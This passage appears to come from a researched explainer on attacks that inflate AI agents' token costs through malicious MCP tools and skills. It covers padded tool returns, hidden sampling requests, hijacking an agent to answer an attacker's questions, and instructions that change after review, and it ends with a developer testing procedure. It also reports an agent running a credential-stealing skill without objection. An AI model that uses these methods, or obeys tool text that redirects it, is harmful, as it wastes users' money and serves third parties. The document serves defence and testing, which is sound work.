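| Direct padding | Input | Add a similar amount of text each time | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 of 16 |
| Changing format | Input | Vary the padding's form and length | $1.07 | $2.99 | 12 of 14 |
| Delayed growth | Input | Stay short at first, then grow | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 of 19 |
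| Scheduled growth | Input | Grow on a fixed schedule while calling the result uncertain | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 of 14 |
| Long answers | Output | Ask the model for lengthy analyses and summaries | $0.06 | $0.81 | 1 of 3 |
| Tool chain | Number of calls | Send the agent around three tools on one server | $0.36 | $1.07 | 2 of 3 |

Of the 69 attacked sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.404. None of the nine harmless sessions with a list price cost more than $0.025. The median attacked session cost about $0.72, roughly 50 times the harmless median of $0.014. But the harmless sessions used a different task, which may explain some of the gap. The prices leave out cache discounts.

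The last two rows come from only three sessions each, too few to rank those attacks against the others. The tool chain also differs from the original scenario because the researchers changed the tools' descriptions as well as their returns.

These attacks don't necessarily leave the user with a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues measured what the sessions cost without assuming that the agent would complete the task, so some users would probably notice that something had gone wrong.

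### Why the factor reached 14,293

A direct-padding attack on Mistral-Large produced the highest total, 14,293 times the input of the first call. The next table gives the median multiple for each of the four attacks the researchers tested on every family.

| Model | Harmless | Direct padding | Changing format | Delayed growth | Scheduled growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 4,205 | 2,428 | 440 |
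| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 107 | 140 | 302 | 331 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 40 | 1 | 113 | 119 |
| Mistral-Large | 24 | 4,337 | 5,561 | 2,394 | 269 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55 | 3,600 | 3,847 | 3,007 | 1,426 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1 | 834 | 617 | 485 | 1,011 |

A factor of 1 means the session ended after a single model call. All the harmless Qwen sessions ended this way, so they don't show how many tokens ordinary tool use takes on that model.

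The factors of 24 to 55 in the harmless cases suggest that the first call was very short compared with what followed. The factor is the session's total input tokens divided by those in the first call, so a short first call makes it much larger. Suppose a session has fifty model calls and each return adds 1,000 tokens. If the first call has 100 tokens, the session uses 1.23 million input tokens, for a factor of 12,300. If the first call has 20,000 tokens, the total rises to 2.23 million but the factor falls to 111.

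The cost also depends heavily on the number of calls. All nine direct-padding sessions on Llama ended within two rounds, so the attack had little chance to run up costs. Attacks that began gently led to longer sessions on Llama and reached higher factors. Across the 24 combinations of model and attack in the table, factors tended to be higher where sessions lasted longer.

In a separate comparison that held the number of calls at four, direct padding raised the cost after cache discounts by 25 percent with one provider and 31 percent with another. Scheduled growth raised it by 19 and 24 percent. Delayed growth made almost no difference with one provider and coincided with a 12 percent fall with the other. Padding therefore does limited damage in a short run, and most of the danger comes from tool outputs that also make the run longer.

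### How a tool can use the host's model directly

The attacks so far depend on the agent reading a tool's result and deciding to continue. An MCP feature called sampling lets a tool server spend tokens more directly. While handling a tool call, the server can ask the host to have its model generate text. An honest file-summary tool might send a file's contents to the model this way and return the summary. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) explains that the server doesn't need its own API key. The user's account pays for the generated text.

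A malicious server can write the whole request, so it doesn't have to get the agent to do anything. It can also run a loop in which it offers the model tools, carries out the model's calls, and sends a new request containing the results. It can repeat this any number of times, and each round costs more because the text accumulates.

The specification recommends that hosts limit how often servers can make requests, cap the number of rounds in a loop, and let the user review each request and refuse it. A host can support sampling without following these recommendations. Each request must state the maximum length of the response, which the host must respect, but the server chooses that maximum and can send another request afterwards.

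Unit 42 demonstrated the problem in an unnamed coding assistant. Its researchers built a code-summarising server that also requested a fictional story from the model, which added about 1,000 words to the response. The assistant condensed the tool's output before showing it, so the user saw only an ordinary summary. The story appeared in the server's log, where few users would look.

If output tokens cost $25 per million, 1,000 words would cost about 3 cents. Unit 42 didn't try to find the largest possible bill. Another host might have displayed the story or asked for approval first. The demonstration shows that hidden generation can work in at least one real product, but not how common or expensive it would be.

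*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that benefits the attacker. A tool that claims to write poems could also have the user's model draft advertisements for the tool's author. The paper adds that a server's data sources, which MCP calls resources, can use sampling in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate for malicious code in both tools and resources, but each category includes several attacks besides sampling. They don't report separate results for sampling or measure how many tokens it uses. They attribute the successes to hosts not checking whether a server's behaviour matches its description.

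### Is sampling still available?

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated sampling, so developers should stop adding it to new software and move existing software to something else. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) says the maintainers may remove it from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Until then, hosts can keep supporting it.

The same version changed how sampling works. A server used to send the host a request whenever it needed text. Now, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it has to answer a tool call with a request for more input. The host then gets the text from its model and repeats the original tool call with the text attached. Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers warns that old sampling code can therefore fail on a new connection. But the protocol's *Sampling* guide for TypeScript developers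 says the older method will keep working for at least twelve months on connections that use the 2025 versions.

A server can use sampling to spend a user's tokens only if the host supports it. The recommended replacement for sampling is for the server to call a model provider directly with its own API key, which would make the tool's publisher pay for the text.

### Getting the agent to do somebody else's work

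A tool can also obtain free work without sampling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built tools that add an unrelated task to the agent's job:

1. The agent calls the tool for the user's task. The tool produces the correct result but holds it back and returns a task from the attacker.
2. The agent takes this for part of the job and works out an answer.
3. The agent calls the tool again and includes its answer. The tool passes the answer to the attacker and returns the result the user needed.

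The attacker gets something from this exchange, unlike an attacker who only makes the agent repeat useless checks. The tool also stays within its permissions, since it only needs to communicate with the agent and an outside server, as many legitimate tools do.

The researchers tested four models on user tasks from the GAIA and GPQA benchmarks described earlier. The attacker's tasks were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The table shows the GAIA results for one agent design, with each model's published MMLU score in the last column for comparison.

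| Model | Average tokens per user task | Change | Attacker's questions answered correctly | Published MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 113,906 → 123,627 | +9% | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50,280 → 45,335 | −10% | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 45,420 → 56,308 | +24% | 76% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78,106 → 71,965 | −8% | 44% | 83% |

The paper's summary gives an average success rate of 77.25 percent and mentions all four model families, but that figure matches the average for DeepSeek alone, across three agent set-ups and both benchmarks. The average for all four models in the table is 63 percent.

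Two models used fewer tokens under attack even though they had more to do. The agents did the user's task differently from run to run, which could save more tokens than the extra question added. For individual groups of tasks, the change in token use ranged from a 26 percent decrease to an increase of slightly more than 100 percent.

*LeechHijack* also measured the extra questions separately. Each generally took more than 6,000 tokens, on average 18.62 percent of what an ordinary user task used. One question rarely pushed token use outside its normal variation, and in browser tasks the tool could insert up to eight before the total stood out. Each attack added about three seconds of run time on average.

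Most of the 6,000 tokens probably went to rereading the context. They cost about 3 cents at $5 per million, but an attacker who sent the same question straight to a model might pay for only a few hundred. The victim therefore loses much more than the attacker saves. An attacker would need a great many victims to make this worthwhile, and would have to accept a higher error rate than a paid account would give.

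The researchers conclude that the attack leaves the agent's performance on the user's own task largely unchanged, and in several set-ups results improved about as often as they got worse. But with an agent framework called Pydantic-AI, accuracy fell in six of seven groups of tasks, by 7 to 25 percentage points. A regular user of that agent might notice the mistakes before the extra cost.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the extra tasks were short questions. The researchers didn't test whether an agent would complete a longer, more valuable task for an attacker, such as writing a program.

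### Skill text that loads at every call

Some add-ons consume tokens even when the agent doesn't use them. The two accounts of OpenClaw in the previous section differ on whether it loads every enabled skill in full at each call or only a short list.

The difference matters most in runs that don't use the skill. If a skill is 5,000 tokens long and the host loads the full text in each of twenty model calls, it adds 100,000 input tokens, which cost 50 cents at full price or about 7 cents with a 90 percent discount on repeated text. If the host loads only a short entry, the skill costs almost nothing unless the agent opens it. Once opened, the text usually stays in the context like any other tool result, so if the agent opened it after the first call, the user would still pay for it in the other nineteen.

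A publisher could therefore waste tokens just by making a skill far too long. Long tool descriptions have a similar effect. These figures are calculations, and none of the studies discussed so far measured the cost of skill text on its own. The padding test supports the reasoning, because it showed that the user paid for the same retained text at each call.

### When the agent runs on a schedule

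The table's thirty-day costs are for an agent that repeats its task every hour, so they equal the extra cost of one run multiplied by 720. The assumed prices are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, except in the second row, which uses the researchers' list prices. No row includes cache discounts.

| What the add-on does | Evidence for the extra cost | One run | Thirty days |
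|---|---|---|---|
| Pads three returns | Measured in one session | $0.012 | $9 |
| Pads returns and prolongs the run | Measured in 69 sessions (median) | $0.70 | $505 |
| Requests 1,000 hidden words through sampling | Demonstrated in one product | $0.03 | $23 |
| Inserts one unrelated question | Measured on four models | $0.03 | $22 |
| Loads a 5,000-token skill at all twenty calls | Calculated | $0.50 | $360 |

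The monthly figures come from multiplying per-run results, since none of these experiments repeated an attack on a schedule. They assume every run goes the same way, but a real agent might ignore the tool on some days or make fewer calls.

The total could also be higher if the agent continues the same conversation each time. Zhang and colleagues started every session afresh, so padding from one session couldn't add to the cost of the next. Suppose a tool returns 10,000 tokens of padding once, in a conversation that the agent resumes every hour, making two model calls each time. Over thirty days, that padding would cost the user $72 at full price, unless the host removed or shortened it.

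An add-on can create scheduled tasks as well as exploit existing ones. ClawSwarm, the networked skill described earlier, checks in every half hour, which would add up to 1,440 check-ins in thirty days. If each took two model calls with a 20,000-token context, they would cost about $288. Most of that would go to rereading the host's own instructions and tool list, so shortening the skill would save very little.

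Scheduled runs also weaken the main protection that MCP recommends for sampling, which is for the user to review each request. The user usually isn't there during an overnight run, so the host has to refuse the request, wait for the user, or approve it automatically. Automatic approval lets the server keep spending the user's tokens.

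## What do registries and security scanners check?

Registries and security scanners mostly look for add-ons that steal data or run harmful code. A skill that only wastes tokens does neither, so it may pass their checks without hiding anything. Registries also differ in how much they check.

| Registry | Who may publish | What the registry checks | Who gets a security scan | What happens on an update |
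|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with an eligible account | Instructions, files, metadata and requested permissions | All users | ClawHub checks the new version before releasing it |
| Official MCP Registry | The verified owner of a GitHub account or web domain | The publisher's identity and the entry's format | Depends on the package registry or marketplace | The publisher submits a new entry, which the registry doesn't scan |
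| Anthropic's marketplace for organisations | Members and owners of the organisation | Third-party skills and plugins that someone uploads or edits | Enterprise customers | Claude scans the new version |

### ClawHub checks before release

ClawHub has become much stricter since early 2026, when, according to the security company Snyk, nobody reviewed new skills for security. After OpenClaw added VirusTotal's scans, ClawHub still published each skill before scanning it. Suspicious skills stayed available with a warning, and only a malicious verdict blocked downloads.

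ClawHub now checks releases before publishing them. OpenClaw says ClawHub won't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each update creates a permanent new version record, so a publisher shouldn't be able to replace the files in a version that has already passed.

Users can report a skill after its release, and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists malicious content, misleading metadata and suspicious installation instructions among the reasons for a report. An unexpectedly high bill isn't on the list, although a user who suspected deliberate waste could report the skill as malicious.

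### The MCP Registry checks who published a server

The official MCP Registry confirms the publisher's identity but leaves most other checking to others. It relies on package registries such as npm, and on the marketplaces that build on its entries, to scan the servers' code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep low-quality and buggy ones. A server that makes agents call it too often might look merely buggy and so stay listed.

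An update needs a new version number, and Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that nobody can edit the metadata of a published version. But for a remote server, that metadata mainly gives the server's address, so the rule doesn't prevent changes to what the server returns.

### Anthropic scans for Enterprise customers

Companies that use Anthropic's Claude can share skills and plugins, which are packages that may contain several skills, among their staff. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its add-on marketplace to Team plan customers in February 2026 and started scanning in August, for Enterprise plans only. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms that scanning is limited to Enterprise plans but doesn't give a start date. It says scanning is on by default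 for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October.

The Team plan accepts groups of two or more, while Enterprise requires at least 20 seats. Novaknown points out that a company of ten would have to pay for 20 seats to get the scan. Anthropic advises everyone else to use skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic, and to audit any others thoroughly. Outside developers can list add-ons in Anthropic's directory, but its terms don't require Anthropic to monitor the listings.

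In the scan, Claude reads the uploaded files and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. A failed skill stays blocked unless someone with the right permission allows it, and that decision covers only one version. The scan doesn't cover skills that were already in the organisation when scanning began, skills that users create with Claude, or organisations with certain privacy settings. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through the developer interface aren't scanned. Anthropic doesn't scan MCP servers either, so the scan wouldn't catch an MCP tool that withholds results or pads its output.

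### How do the scanners work?

The simplest method is to calculate a short fingerprint of a file's contents, called a hash, and look it up in a database of known malware. ClawScan, ClawHub's audit program, offers VirusTotal hash lookups for single files, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev.

A lookup finds only what someone has already identified as harmful, so it misses newly written instructions like those in the fake Yahoo Finance skill. ClawHub used to show how many of about sixty antivirus vendors on VirusTotal had flagged each skill, according to an earlier version of OpenClaw's audit page. The current version, *Security Audits*, lists Tencent's A.I.G scanner instead.

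Pattern rules search text and code for features that attacks often have, such as commands that collect files and send them to an outside address. ClawHub runs SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that sorts its findings by this kind of pattern. An audit page on ClawHub shows categories for data theft, prompt injection and "trigger abuse", which includes skill descriptions so broad that an agent might load the skill for unrelated tasks.

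Pattern rules can also flag harmless text. In ClawHub's *SF Plugin Core Assets Test*, an audit of a plugin for the business software Salesforce, a rule matched wording associated with prompt injection. The reviewing model classified the plugin as benign, but ClawHub still asked for a human review.

Scanners can also have a language model read the whole add-on. VirusTotal uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which starts with SKILL.md and continues through the scripts and documents that file refers to. The model summarises what the skill does, regardless of how it is described. It reports whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could make an agent behave unsafely.

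ClawScan uses a model to check whether the publisher has disclosed a skill's powers and whether those powers suit the skill's purpose. The model's input includes the skill's files, its requested permissions, and the other scanners' findings. A skill that publishes posts, for instance, needs access to an account. ClawHub may rate it medium risk because it could do real damage, without treating it as malicious.

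A model can assess instructions that match no rule, so it is the most useful of these methods for skills written in ordinary prose. But it can misjudge them, and an attacker may have written the text it reads.

### Why scanners warn more often than they block

Most skills are harmless, so even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.3 percent of skills are malicious, as in ESET's latest figures, and a scanner catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of harmless skills. Among 100,000 skills, it would flag 300 malicious ones and 997 harmless ones. About three in four flags would be wrong, and a registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose many useful ones.

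A serious finding doesn't necessarily mean an attack. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that 534 skills, or 13.4 percent of those scanned, each had at least one critical security issue. Novaknown reports that Snyk's scan found 76 confirmed malicious payloads. Many of the other flagged skills were probably careless or risky rather than malicious. But at least eight skills that Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published its results.

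ClawHub handles this uncertainty with several labels. "Malicious" means users shouldn't install the skill, while "Review" and "Warn" leave the decision to them. ClawHub also hides low-confidence findings from the public page. This keeps the page readable, but it could hide weak signs of needless work along with false alarms.

### Do any of the scanners look for wasted tokens?

The published descriptions concentrate on theft, harmful code and misuse of permissions.

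| Check | What it looks for | Does it cover excess token use? |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's risk analysis | Prompt injection, misuse of tools, exposed credentials, unsafe code, excessive powers | Not named |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Data theft, prompt injection and overly broad triggers, among other patterns | Broad triggers can be one cause |
| VirusTotal's model review | Outside code, access to sensitive data, network use, unsafe instructions | Not named |
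| Anthropic's scan | Hidden code, data transfers, tampering with Claude's safeguards | Outside its stated purpose |

Snyk's results have a similar focus. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) gives malware, prompt injection and exposed secrets as examples of the critical issues Snyk counted.

Anthropic, the most direct about its scan's limits, says the scan looks for add-ons built to misuse the access they get and won't catch one that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious. A deliberate token drain is malicious, but it doesn't have to misuse any access, so the scan may miss it.

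A token drain could also easily pass ClawHub's main test, which is whether a skill's name, description, permissions and contents fit together. The malicious expense-report skill from an earlier section reads receipts, checks them and writes reports, as expected, and it needs no unusual permissions. To catch it, the reviewing model would have to flag three checks per receipt as too many, which ClawHub's documented criteria don't require.

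Some checks could still catch a wasteful add-on indirectly. A rule against broad triggers might flag a coordinator skill like those in *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, and a source-code review like the one in *OverServe* can catch at least the cruder designs.

A registry would also need a rule to enforce. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans deceptive content, as well as tools that spend or charge money without clear human approval, but it doesn't mention token use. A skill that wasted tokens on purpose would presumably break the ban on deception, but a moderator would have to show intent.

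No scanner can determine the full token cost from the files alone, because it depends on how often the agent repeats a step and on what remote tools return. But scanners could report the token length of a skill's instructions and of each tool's description, and flag retries that have no limit. These would be easy to add to the existing checks and wouldn't require proof of intent.

### What happens when outside content changes after the scan?

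A scan covers only what an add-on contains on the day of the scan. In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated this weakness with the harmless test skill mentioned earlier, which offered to design web pages. The skill's files contained no malicious code, but they referred the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled for help setting up a design tool.

According to Constantin, every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and later changed the outside page. The new content collected only users' email addresses.

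In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill's files and its review on GitHub, where the skill was still available three months later. This confirms how the skill got into a public collection, but the figure of 26,000 agents, some on company accounts, comes from AIR, which sells security products. AIR says in *Plugin4Shell*, published in September, that it "seized control" of the agents, although the test did nothing so serious.

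A token drain could work the same way. The outside page might contain ordinary set-up notes during the review and a long series of needless checks a month later. Scanning the skill again wouldn't reveal the change, because its own files would be the same. The scanner would also have to read the linked pages, and reread them whenever they changed.

Registries can avoid the problem by forbidding remote instructions. Every instruction the agent needs would then have to be in the skill's folder, where a reviewer can read it and any change creates a new version. ClawHub already bans some cases, such as installers that download and run content nobody can readily review. Banning all outside pages would go too far, since many skills exist to look things up. A registry could let skills use outside pages for information but not for instructions, although models don't always distinguish the two.

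### Why did pinned versions sometimes change?

Pinning should prevent an add-on from changing after review. A marketplace records the hash of the version it approved, and the agent installs only that version. This works only if the agent compares the download with the recorded hash.

The coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the approved version of a plugin but didn't verify that they had received it. AIR named this flaw Plugin4Shell and disclosed it on 17 September 2026. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the replacement could arrive without the user doing anything.

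The attacker must first control the repository. A malicious publisher already does, and an outsider may be able to take over someone else's. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were taken over this way, affecting 134,000 agents by its own count.

The remedy is a short check after the download, in which the agent compares the version on disk with the approved one and stops if they differ. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem alone, because this comparison has to happen inside the agent. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google planned none for Gemini CLI, which it was retiring.

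MCP uses the same kind of check for one type of downloadable package. The publisher supplies a hash with the package's entry. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry doesn't validate the hash, but the user's MCP software does before installing the package.

Pinning a version also protects only the developers who do it. Anthropic warns that a request to its API gets the latest version of a skill unless the developer specifies another, so an upload by anyone in the same workspace can immediately change what production agents run. Anthropic recommends pinning versions in production, repeating the full security review for every update, and comparing hashes before deployment.

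These steps would stop a publisher from adding needless checks to a skill after its review, but they don't cover a remote tool server's replies.

### Instructions that reviewers don't see

Reviewers can also miss instructions that are already in a skill's files. In October 2026, VirusTotal reported that some malicious skills among the 35,878 it analyzed hide instructions from reviewers. People had submitted these skills to VirusTotal, so they aren't a random sample of what registries offer.

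An attacker can hide text from a reviewer when the reviewer and the agent receive different versions of the same document. For example, a person may see a formatted page while the agent gets the underlying text. Reviewers and scanners should therefore examine the exact text that the host will send to the model.

A registry can also refuse files that its scanners can't read. Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub's audit rules reject any skill that contains them.

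### Removal from a registry doesn't uninstall a skill

When a registry discovers a malicious add-on, it can stop new installations, but existing copies may keep working. After the credential-stealing skills were taken down from skills.sh, users still had to remove their own copies, according to TechRadar. By contrast, Novaknown reports that Microsoft scans and signs every extension for its code editor, VS Code, and if it later blocks an extension, it also uninstalls it from users' machines. Without a similar way to uninstall skills, a token drain could keep adding to users' bills long after the registry had removed it.

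## How can a developer test a skill for token costs before using it?

A developer can run the same tasks with and without the skill and compare token use. Reading the skill is cheaper and catches the cruder malicious skills, so the trial comes near the end of the procedure below. In the table, "official guidance" means advice from companies that make agents or from the maintainers of the skill format.

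| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the agent needs the skill | Experiments |
| 2. Identify the publisher and source | Official guidance |
| 3. Read every instruction and script | Official guidance |
| 4. List the skill's outside dependencies | Official guidance |
| 5. Keep a fixed copy of the reviewed files | Official guidance |
| 6. Look for signs of needless work | Experiments |
| 7. Run a metered trial | Official guidance for comparing runs and counting tokens, experiments for repeating runs and limiting spending |
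| 8. Repeat the review and trial after changes | Both |

The detailed checklist in Anthropic's guide for companies leaves out token costs. The guide recommends approving a skill based on five points: whether it activates for the right requests, works on its own, works alongside other skills, gets the agent to follow its instructions, and produces good results. A skill that wastes tokens but returns correct answers could pass all five.

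### Does the agent need the skill?

Many skills don't improve results. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills on ten tasks each, using four combinations of host and model. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6 to 76.9 percent. Four skills improved results, two made them worse, and the other 92 had no statistically significant effect, although ten tasks per skill may be too few to detect a small benefit.

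The most useful skill covered Viper, a library for managing a program's settings, and raised the pass rate from 60 to 77 percent. Without the skill, agents didn't use Viper in half of the runs and wrote their own substitutes.

A developer can start by running a few typical tasks without the skill to see what goes wrong. If the agent already does them well, the skill will add little besides token costs. If the agent keeps leaving something out, a few lines of the developer's own instructions may be enough. Hoppe considers writing one's own skills the best protection.

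### What to read and record

The safest way to find a product's skill is through the product's own website, since attackers can publish copies under look-alike names. Developers may also get skills they didn't choose to install when they download another person's code. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) explains that Claude Code loads skills from a project's folders once the user trusts the project. Developers therefore need to review project folders and plugins as well as their personal skills folder.

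According to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?*, OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them. Under Anthropic's checklist, the reviewer reads every file, lists every command and tool the skill tells the agent to use, and runs the scripts in a sandbox. Someone other than the skill's author should do the review.

A model can help review a skill but may miss problems. Datadog Security Labs tested a skill called Clawsights, which sends the user's GitHub credentials to an outside website. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the theft and refused to continue, but in later tests Claude Code with Opus 4.7 ran the skill without objecting.

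Claude Code also lets a skill include commands that the host runs, inserting their output into the skill before the model sees it. The reviewer should check how long that output can get, because a one-line command could add a very large file to the context. Organisations can turn these commands off for most skills.

The list of dependencies should include web pages, software packages, tool servers and paid services. For each web address, the developer should check who owns the domain. AIR's demonstration skill linked to a domain that was named after Stitch, Google's design tool, but belonged to AIR. Hoppe points out that the rest of the skill looked like good engineering practice. If the agent needs only a page's current text, the developer can save that text in the skill's folder and remove the link.

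After the review, the developer should save the files along with their hash and install the skill from that copy. Anthropic also recommends recording each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest test results. Adding the token counts from the trial would make later changes easier to spot.

### Which instructions suggest needless work?

The attacks in earlier sections suggest six questions to ask while reading.

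| Question | How the instruction can waste tokens | When it may be legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the skill delay the result behind repeated stages? | Each stage can add model calls | A software release needs several approvals |
| Does it require retries without a limit, or after a step has worked? | The agent repeats finished work | An outside service sometimes fails, and a few retries are enough |
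| Does it demand long text with no use? | The model writes the text and rereads it at later calls | The user needs a written record |
| Does it load large reference files? | The host may resend them at every later call | The task needs most of the material |
| Does it hide tool activity from the user? | The user can't see the extra work | The chat shows a short status message and the full log remains available |
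| Does it send the agent to other skills first? | The agent does their work as well | The task uses what those skills produce |

Each of these instructions can have a good reason, so the developer should check what goes wrong without it by removing the step from a copy of the skill and running the same task again. If the results stay as good over several runs, the step is probably unnecessary. Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills* similarly advises skill authors to remove instructions that lead to needless checks or unwanted intermediate files.

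### How to run a metered trial

The developer needs a set of realistic tasks with results that are easy to check. Agent Skills suggests starting with two or three tasks, while *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026), a guide for OpenAI's Codex, recommends 10 to 20. Some should be tasks the skill isn't meant for, to test whether the agent loads it anyway.

The trial then has four steps:

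1. Set up a separate test environment with only the permissions the tasks need, and use an account with a low spending limit.
2. Run each task several times with the skill and several times without it. Start a new session for every run, so that text from one can't affect the next.
3. For each run, record the input tokens, output tokens, model calls, tool calls, time, cost and whether the task succeeded.
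4. Repeat some of the tasks with the developer's usual skills installed.

The last step matters for attacks like the one in *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, where the malicious skill wastes tokens by sending the agent through other skills. If the developer tests it alone, there are no other skills to send the agent through, so the test won't reveal the waste.

Both sets of runs should use the same model, host, settings and wording, because a difference in wording or settings could be mistaken for an attack. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* tested one model on five programming tasks and found that replacing a detailed task description with a short one raised spending by 30 percent on average and by 115 percent on one task. The average run cost 12 cents at the lowest reasoning setting and 56 cents at the highest.

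Caching can also distort the comparison, because one run may get a discount on text cached by an earlier one. A developer can reduce this problem by alternating runs with and without the skill and by recording cached input separately.

A skill can raise the cost of a run much more than it raises the token count. In the same study, output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51 percent of the cost, because most of the input came from the cache. If a run reads 200,000 cached input tokens at $0.50 per million, that input costs 10 cents. A skill that makes the model write 5,000 more output tokens at $25 per million raises the token count by about 2.5 percent but adds 12.5 cents to the bill, which is more than all the cached input cost.

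If a run reaches the spending limit, the developer should record its cost as "at least" that amount. Excluding such runs would remove the most expensive ones from the comparison. The developer also shouldn't rely on the agent to estimate its costs in advance. Bai and colleagues found that models consistently underestimated their token use, and that their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most.

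Some tools automate parts of this work. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes one that runs tests in separate contexts and records tokens and time for each. NVIDIA's evaluator runs every test with and without the skill, in separate sandboxes and on two hosts. *SkillTester* (2026) also compares a skill with a no-skill baseline and adds a set of security tests.

The same kind of trial works for a tool server, but the log should also include the length of each tool return.

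### A worked example from SkillBloat

The meditation-log task from *SKILLBLOAT* shows what a large increase would look like in a trial. The table compares the token and command counts reported by Zheng and Chen with those for the original skill.

| Version of the skill | Tokens | Token ratio | Commands | Command ratio | Tokens per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38,410 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12,800 |
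| After first round | 386,807 | 10.1 | 9 | 3 | 43,000 |
| After further rewriting | 1,013,561 | 26.4 | 28 | 9.3 | 36,200 |

Kundel and Chua recommend counting commands to catch an agent that has started looping. That would help here, but token use rose more than the command count. A developer who investigated only when the command count rose at least fivefold would miss the first attacked version, even though it used ten times as many tokens.

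Repeated runs would probably show smaller ratios, because Zheng and Chen kept the runs that used the most tokens. They also compared the malicious skill with the original, but a developer who has only the malicious version would compare it with running the agent without a skill, which could give a higher or lower ratio.

### Why isn't one run enough?

A tenfold increase is easy to notice, but smaller ones can be due to chance. The spread of 1.34 in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* is a geometric standard deviation, so if run lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of identical runs fall between the median divided by 1.34 and the median times 1.34. Bai and colleagues' usual twofold gap implies a similar spread of about 1.4, although some tasks vary far more.

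The next table uses the same assumption to show how much two medians can differ by chance when a skill has no effect. The ratio between them would exceed the listed figure about once in 40 comparisons.

| Runs with the skill and runs without it | Spread of 1.34 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 of each | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 of each | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 of each | 1.4 | 2.0 |

One run of each kind wouldn't reliably detect the attacks in *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, which added 50 to 81 percent to the token costs of single tasks. Five runs of each would reveal most of those increases on a task with ordinary variation, but not on one that varies widely between runs. A developer who tests ten tasks separately also has about a 22 percent chance that at least one will exceed its limit by luck, so an unusual result on one task is a reason to run that task again.

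The median, or middle value, limits the influence of a single odd run. Suppose five runs without a skill use 29,000, 34,000, 38,000, 47,000 and 61,000 tokens. Five runs with it use 52,000, 58,000, 66,000, 71,000 and 410,000. The medians are 38,000 and 66,000, a ratio of 1.7. The averages are 41,800 and 131,400, a ratio of 3.1.

The median describes a typical run better, but the user still has to pay for the run that used 410,000 tokens. A skill that loops on one request in five could add a lot to the user's bill without changing the median much. The developer should read the log of the 410,000-token run before deciding what happened.

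### How to choose a threshold

A developer needs a threshold for the cost increase in dollars as well as for the ratio. The first attacked version of the meditation skill added $1.89 to a 21-cent task. On a task costing $2.67, the GPT-5.5 average in that study, a 70 percent increase would add almost as much. A developer who looked only at ratios would investigate the first increase but might ignore the second.

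One reasonable rule is to investigate a skill if its median token use is more than twice the baseline or if it would add more than a chosen amount to the monthly bill. With a limit of $50 and 100 runs a month, an added cost of more than 50 cents per run would need an explanation. The twofold limit suits trials with at least three runs of each kind and ordinary variation in token use. Tasks with more variation need more runs or a higher limit.

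The trial can be expensive. Running ten tasks five times with the skill and five times without it makes 100 runs, which would cost $21 at 21 cents each but $267 at $2.67 each, even if the skill added nothing. The developer can save money by starting with one run of each kind for every task. If one task uses ten times as many tokens with the skill, the developer can probably find the reason in its log, and the remaining runs may be unnecessary. If the differences are small, the developer can repeat two or three of the cheaper tasks.

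### How many extra tokens do ordinary skills use?

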